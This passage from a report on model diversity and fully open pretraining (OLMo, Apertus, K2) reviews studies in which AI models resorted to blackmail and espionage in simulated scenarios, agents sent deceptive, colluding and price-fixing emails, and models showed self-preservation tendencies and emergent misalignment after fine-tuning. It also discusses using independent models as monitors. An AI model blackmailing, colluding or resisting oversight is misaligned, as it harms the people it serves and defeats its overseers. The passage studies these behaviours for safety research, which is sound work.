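Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was one of the least varied of twelve topics, and that it was wrong to describe the answers as falling into two groups. In answers from 43 open-weight models, supplied by Jiang's team, 90.2 per cent compared time to a river and only 3.3 per cent compared it to weaving. In answers from 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5 per cent used the river comparison. The prompts and the models' ages differed, so this does not show that open-weight models are less varied than others. Still, the 43 open-weight models produced very little variety by default, although changing the prompt reliably increased it.

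These results suggest that many models can have the same first response to a situation, which would matter more if the response were harmful. Comparing time to a river is not a failure, so the results alone provide little evidence about safety.

### Whether models misbehave together

Shared errors on benchmarks are only indirect evidence of shared misalignment, because post-training can change a model's dispositions without changing its knowledge much. To find out whether different models share dispositions, researchers have to test them in situations where they might misbehave.

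In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 leading models in simulated scenarios. The models came from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces an account of the tests. Models that would ordinarily refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. Anthropic knew of no such cases in real use at the time.

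Separate training at several companies evidently did not prevent this kind of behaviour, but the models did not necessarily inherit it from a common source. The scenarios made a goal conflict with good conduct, and capable models might respond similarly because that conflict is difficult to handle, just as they all fail hard questions. Either way, an operator would be in trouble if a situation pushed every available model towards blackmail, because no sound model would be left to report the problem.

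Finding blackmail in many models also doesn't establish that they resort to it in the same scenarios. If two models do, an operator cannot trust either to report the other in those scenarios. Researchers would have to publish results for each scenario to show whether the models fail together.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied misconduct that nobody had set out to provoke. In 20 simulations, each covering a year, agents running on 13 leading models managed competing vending-machine businesses. The agents were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions mentioned neither honesty nor deception. Of the 2,583 emails they sent one another, 12.6 per cent contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor running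 on Gemini 3 Pro to fix prices.

Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations, and about three quarters of the agents sent at least one during a simulated year. How well a model ran a business did not predict how often it misbehaved. However, these results are only rates, and two models with very different rates could still misbehave in the same circumstances.

Li and colleagues' other results suggest that an agent's circumstances strongly affect its behavior. An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had received one, and 1.58 times as high if it was low on stock. Calculations of independence usually assume that models do not influence one another, but in a market like this one, agents from separate lineages could start deceiving at the same time because one provoked the others or because they all ran low on stock.

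In another set of tests, *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found that the kind of misbehaviour depended on the model family. Models took harmful actions in 22 to 98 per cent of agent tasks, and some families had opposite tendencies in scenarios that tested loyalty and self-preservation. A mixture of families might therefore be less likely to fail all at once in any one type of situation, even if every member fails often.

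Data on models' opinions come closest to allowing a case-by-case comparison. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured which side each model leaned towards on a range of questions and correlated the leanings of each pair of models. Most pairs leaned the same way more often than not, and the correlation was stronger between models from one family, such as two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, than between models from different companies. Studies of factual errors found the same pattern, but a leaning on a disputed topic is a much milder disposition than a willingness to deceive.

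Other research tests whether the same bad training data corrupts different models. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code, nearly all of them twice. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3 model became misaligned both times. Seven models, including two smaller Qwen3 models, showed no consistent effect, and the results for the other three varied between runs. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a clear result in only one of two runs, so even closely related models did not always react the same way.

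Which training examples do the most harm seems to depend less on model family. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) ranked training examples by how much each contributed to emergent misalignment in Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples left every model less misaligned than removing the least influential fifth. A ranking made for one model sometimes worked best on a model from a different family. If builders fine-tune Qwen and Llama on the same public dataset, a small part of it could therefore misalign derivatives of both, despite their separate pretraining.

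## OLMo and what releasing data and code adds

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the training text, the design or the post-training is responsible. To find out, somebody has to pretrain a second model that changes one of these and keeps the rest the same, which requires the original text and code as well as the weights. Fully open models come with all three, so in principle anyone can use them to start a new lineage and choose how it differs from the old one. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are among the best documented, so they are a good test of whether people actually do this.

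### What Ai2 releases

Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 with its main pretraining mix of 6 trillion tokens and the pool of 9 trillion tokens they chose it from. They also published the text for the later training stages, the code for every step from cleaning text to testing the finished model, the training logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Another team can use the pool to make a different mix, for instance by leaving out a source it distrusts. It can use the code to change the filters, the architecture or the random starting weights. It can also resume training from a checkpoint saved before some change and continue differently. The logs help a team notice when its run has gone wrong. For teams that can't afford a full run, Ai2 provides a sample of 150 billion tokens.

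Ai2's newest base models are much smaller. *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights and 1,707 checkpoints. Four fifths of their layers keep a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, and training the largest takes about a week on 128 processors. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents code for much larger mixture-of-experts models, with up to about a trillion weights. Ai2 is using this code for the next generation of Olmo.

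Published data can also help people find flaws in models without new pretraining. Ai2 reports that outside researchers have used its releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. If researchers trace a flaw to particular documents, they can warn others who trained on the same public collection.

### What each kind of access allows

The table compares what a team can vary with different kinds of access. The computing figures come from Ettinger and colleagues and from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The figures are only roughly comparable because the models differ in size and the processors differ in speed.

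| What the team has | What it can vary | Computing needed, in processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model through an API | Instructions, tools and harness; some providers also offer limited fine-tuning | None for training |
| Weights | Everything after the original pretraining | About 76,000 to adapt a 70-billion-weight Llama to South-East Asian languages |
| A published recipe without the data | Design, starting weights and text, but the team has to gather the text | About 2.8 million for a model like DeepSeek-V3 |
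| Full data and code, starting from a late checkpoint | The last stages of pretraining | At most 18,000 to repeat the second stage of Olmo 3 32B |
| Full data and code, starting from random weights | Any one ingredient, with the others held fixed | About 1 million for the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B |

Training Olmo 3 32B, including post-training, cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. This figure excludes the experiments that led to the final recipe. Another team can skip many of those experiments and most of the work of collecting text, but it still has to pay for the training run.

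Starting from a late checkpoint is far cheaper. One pass through Olmo 3's second stage, 100 billion tokens of more selective text, would cost less than $40,000 at the same price. The experiment with random rewards on two checkpoints of one OLMo 2 model showed that a change at this stage can matter. But the new model keeps whatever the original learned from the first 5.5 trillion tokens, so it is much closer to a derivative than to a new lineage.

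### What counts as open source

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Its *ATO 2026* (2026) summarises the definition's purpose as giving users the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. Developers have to provide the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They don't have to publish the data itself, since some of it may be private or under copyright. A model can therefore meet this definition without being fully open.

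Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases met the data requirement, which is striking because the requirement is so mild. The evidence is less clear than this suggests, however, because beside the finding Mozilla lists ten points from the Initiative's older definition of open-source software, which don't mention training data. Mozilla's introduction also praises a Swiss national model whose makers released the weights, data and training code. The sixteen presumably leave out such projects, so the finding applies to prominent releases and not to all open models.

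The difference between a standard that calls for releasing the training data and one that calls only for a good description of it may matter less for variety than it seems. A team with only the description has to gather its own version, which costs more but will probably contain different pages.

### Repeating closed and restricted models

People have been repeating other developers' pretraining since GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020 without releasing its weights. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, pretrained GPT-Neo in 2021 on the Pile, a public collection of text it had assembled. Meta followed in 2022 with OPT, whose largest version had 175 billion weights, as many as GPT-3. Part of OPT's training text came from the Pile, so these two alternatives to GPT-3 shared some training text.

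The same thing happened after Llama. Meta had described Llama's training text but not published it, so in April 2023 the company Together and several partners rebuilt it from the description and called it RedPajama. Researchers at Berkeley then used RedPajama to pretrain OpenLLaMA, with Llama's architecture and training settings. They wanted a model that closely resembled Llama and could replace it, without its restrictive licence.

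GPT-Neo, OPT and OpenLLaMA were new lineages, but their makers chose the ingredients to match an existing model. Text that people gathered to imitate Llama also became part of a later model's pretraining. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the arXiv papers in OLMo 2's training mix originally came from RedPajama.

### Marin, Apertus and K2

Other groups now develop fully open models too, and they differ in how much they borrow from existing work. Marin, led by researchers at Stanford, publishes its experiments as they run, which is unusual. Its first models, from 2025, used mostly familiar components, including Llama-style architectures and public datasets such as DCLM and Nvidia's filtered web text.

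The developers of Apertus, the Swiss model, made more distinctive choices. Working at two universities and the national supercomputing centre, they trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages, with roughly 40 per cent of the text in languages other than English. They removed pages from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the owners opted out. They also changed the optimiser and part of the feed-forward networks. Much of the text still came from public web collections, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists Apertus's tokenizer as one made by Mistral. Olmo 3's tokenizer is based on one of OpenAI's. A model trained from scratch with a borrowed tokenizer can have the same kind of rarely trained "glitch" tokens as a model built from another model's weights.

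The K2 models come from LLM360, a project of the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, and are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The latest generation has six models with up to 375 billion weights. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) describes a new design and new data. In ordinary attention, one set of weights determines what a token passes on to later tokens. Some K2 models have several such sets and choose among them for each token, as a mixture-of-experts model does with its feed-forward networks. A 36-billion-weight model with this design nearly matched a conventional one with 32 billion, while using a seventh as many weights per token.

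LLM360 also used language models to generate about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. Other projects have this text only if they download it, which should make K2's mistakes more distinctive. But K2 may also have picked up some of the errors of the models that wrote the text, on a far larger scale than a model trained on another model's answers only in post-training.

Four of the six K2 models share one recipe and a 22-trillion-token corpus. Because these four differ in little besides size, researchers can use them to study its effect, but the models probably also make many of the same mistakes.

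A model may also be only partly open at first, as K2 was. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training data was still missing when the weights came out on 3 September. Xing's November paper lists the data among the released materials. In between, outsiders could fine-tune K2 but couldn't pretrain a variant on the same text.

### Who has pretrained from OLMo's materials

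In the largest outside run, Google worked with Ai2 to try to reproduce Olmo 3 7B, repeating the first two stages of its pretraining to test Google's training software and processors. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run started from Ai2's random initial weights and used its public text mix. Over 5.93 trillion tokens, the new model's prediction error followed Ai2's published curve and ended at the same level.

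Ai2's logs and tests helped the team find a mistake. At one point Google's model seemed to be doing better than the original, but tests on unseen text showed that it had memorised some of its training text because of a fault in the data-loading software. Without a reference run, the team might have mistaken the better results for a real improvement.

Google's model took as much computing as a new lineage, but the engineers had every reason to keep it close to Olmo 3. Because it started from the same random weights as Olmo 3, it would not count as independent even by the ancestry tests' definition. The team also trained a version from different random weights for 3.5 per cent of the full run, and its error followed almost the same curve. Similar average error doesn't prove that two models make the same mistakes, but other evidence suggests that changing only the starting weights makes little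 difference to a model's predictions. In Kishino and colleagues' comparison, the predictions of pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed were more alike than those of a typical base model and its fine-tuned derivative. By that measure, repeating pretraining faithfully can add less variety than an ordinary fine-tune.

Other researchers have studied scientific questions by pretraining smaller models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combined many experiments in a single run, which trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 210 billion tokens of OLMo 2's text, about 5 per cent of the total. The run took 15 days on eight processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. According to the paper, this was just within the researchers' budget, and training a 7-billion-weight model the same way would have taken several weeks on 128 processors.

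*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on unfinished models, trained models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights using OLMo 2's design and 50 billion tokens of its more selectively chosen text. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) tested ways to combine data sources on OLMo-style models with up to 530 million weights.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) comes closest to deliberate variation. Its models, which have up to 2.5 billion weights, use OLMo 2's architecture and tokenizer but were trained on a custom mix of text. More than a quarter of that mix is Reddit posts, news articles and books, none of which was a separate source in OLMo 2's main pretraining mix. The researchers wanted to study why post-training makes answers less varied, not to compete with OLMo.

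OLMo's weights have almost certainly been fine-tuned far more often than its text has been used to pretrain new models. An exact comparison is difficult because Hugging Face's counts of derivatives miss models pretrained from random weights on that text, but cost alone makes the imbalance likely. Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base on about 2.15 million examples for *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study of creativity. The base model had already learned from 5.9 trillion tokens, and no academic group could easily repeat that training at that size.

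Full openness has therefore led to new lineages, but the known ones are either small research models or a close copy. Researchers needed models like these to separate the effects of starting weights and training text on the transfer of preferences, but none of them gives a company another capable model to use as a monitor.

DeepSeek published a detailed report on DeepSeek-V3 but not the training text, yet Moonshot and Thinking Machines borrowed the design for very large models of their own. Both companies could afford to gather their own text and would probably have pretrained something anyway, so these models don't prove that a published recipe adds more lineages than full openness does. They do suggest that a shortage of computing power holds back new large models more than a shortage of public data does. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with OLMo may also understate OLMo's influence, since companies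 that don't disclose their training text could be using Ai2's without anyone knowing.

### When everyone uses the public recipe

A full release makes an independent training run cheaper, but it also makes copying the easiest choice. A new team can avoid expensive mistakes by adopting a tested data mix, filter and training settings, so each team has a good reason to make the same choices as the others. Kleinberg and Raghavan described the same incentive for firms choosing a hiring algorithm.

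OLMo's own training data comes largely from shared sources. According to *OLMo-Detect*, the web pages in OLMo 2's main mix came from DCLM, the code from the StarCoder collection, and most of the rest from Ai2's earlier Dolma collection. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that Olmo 3's pretraining uses largely the same types of sources as other open recipes, though they added a large new collection of scientific PDFs. DCLM also provided 40 per cent of the text in the custom mix for *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, the most deliberately varied of the outside projects.

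Post-training also connects models. Ettinger and colleagues taught Olmo 3 to reason partly with synthetic examples that contain long written-out reasoning. A team that reuses Ai2's published examples will train its model on the same synthetic text, even if it changed everything about pretraining.

A hypothetical example shows why changing the training text matters more than repeating the training run. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, 15 because its training text lacks the answer and 15 by chance. A second model trained on the same text has the same 15 gaps and also makes 15 chance errors. Both models miss an average of 85 × (15/85)², or about 2.6, of the other 85 questions, so they share about 18 errors in total.

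If the second team instead changes the text so that only 5 of its 15 gaps match the first model's, both models miss those 5 questions. Each model may also miss some of the 10 questions that only the other's text fails to cover, which adds 3.5 shared errors on average. Both miss about 2.3 of the remaining 75 by chance. The total is about 11 shared errors, close to the 9 expected from fully independent models. The second run needs about the same computing in both cases.

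Because OLMo's training data is public, a team can see which sources the model learned from and train a new model on others. If the data were closed, the team would have to guess which sources to change. But public data leads to different models only if developers want them, and most people who repeat a recipe judge success by how closely they match the original's scores.

Overlap between models is still easier to account for when the training recipe they share is public. If the developers of two models disclose that both were trained on DCLM, an operator can consider that before using one model to check the other. An operator can't do this with Inkling's published list of data types.

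### How far behind fully open models are

An independent model is of limited use for oversight if it is too weak. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3.1, a version trained with longer reinforcement learning, to other fully open models and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B.

| Test, score in per cent | Olmo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Apertus 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.3 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
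| Programming (LiveCodeBench v3) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
| Short factual questions (PopQA) | 30.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 30.7 |

Olmo 3.1 did better than Qwen at mathematics and worse at science and programming, although it was trained on about a sixth as much text. Apertus did very badly at mathematics and programming, partly because its developers had not trained it to reason at length. But it scored highest on short factual questions, and it has more than twice as many weights as Olmo or Qwen, which helps a model store facts. A model that is poor overall can still be useful for checking some kinds of answer.

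Qwen 3 is no longer a leading model. For September 2026, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists the largest K2-Horizon model at 37.8 on a general index of ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 48.6 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and 45.6 for a Qwen model with a third as many weights as K2-Horizon. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reproduces a post in which Artificial Analysis gives K2-Horizon 47, up 30 points on its predecessor. K2-Horizon, the best fully open model, had almost caught up with the Chinese open-weight models if the higher score is right, but was well behind them if the lower one is. Open-weight models in turn trail closed models by about four months, according to Mozilla.

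Few people had adopted K2-Horizon by then. Interconnects reports about 1,200 downloads for the largest version, compared with 410,000 for GLM-5.3, which was released the same day. These figures are very early, but they suggest that good test results and full openness aren't enough to draw builders away from familiar model families.

### Who pays for new pretraining

Fully open pretraining depends on a few funders and experts. GeekWire reported in May 2026 that at least ten people had left Ai2 for Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. The chair of Ai2's board had said in March that extreme-scale model work was "really hard" inside a non-profit. GeekWire had also reported earlier, citing people familiar with the matter, that Ai2's main funder was expected to favour practical applications over building open models, though the funder said it was still developing its strategy.

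Public money has filled part of the gap. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for open AI infrastructure, which began operating in May. At Olmo 3's price, the award would pay for about 55 complete training runs. The real number will be far lower, because the money also has to cover research and larger models cost more.

Nathan Lambert, one of Olmo 3's developers, launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in 2025 to call for at least one American laboratory with 10,000 or more advanced processors for training open models. Its main concern is that American researchers and companies have come to depend on Chinese models. A laboratory with 10,000 processors of the kind Ai2 used could in principle repeat all of Olmo 3 32B's training in less than six days.

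The variety such a laboratory added would depend on how it divided its computing. One very large model would be more useful to most builders and would have a better chance of competing with Qwen or Kimi, but if it succeeded, those builders might all use it as their base. Several smaller models, trained on different text and with different teacher models, would give operators more independent checks, though each would be less capable. Apertus took about 6 million processor-hours, enough for nearly six pretraining runs the size of Olmo 3 32B's.
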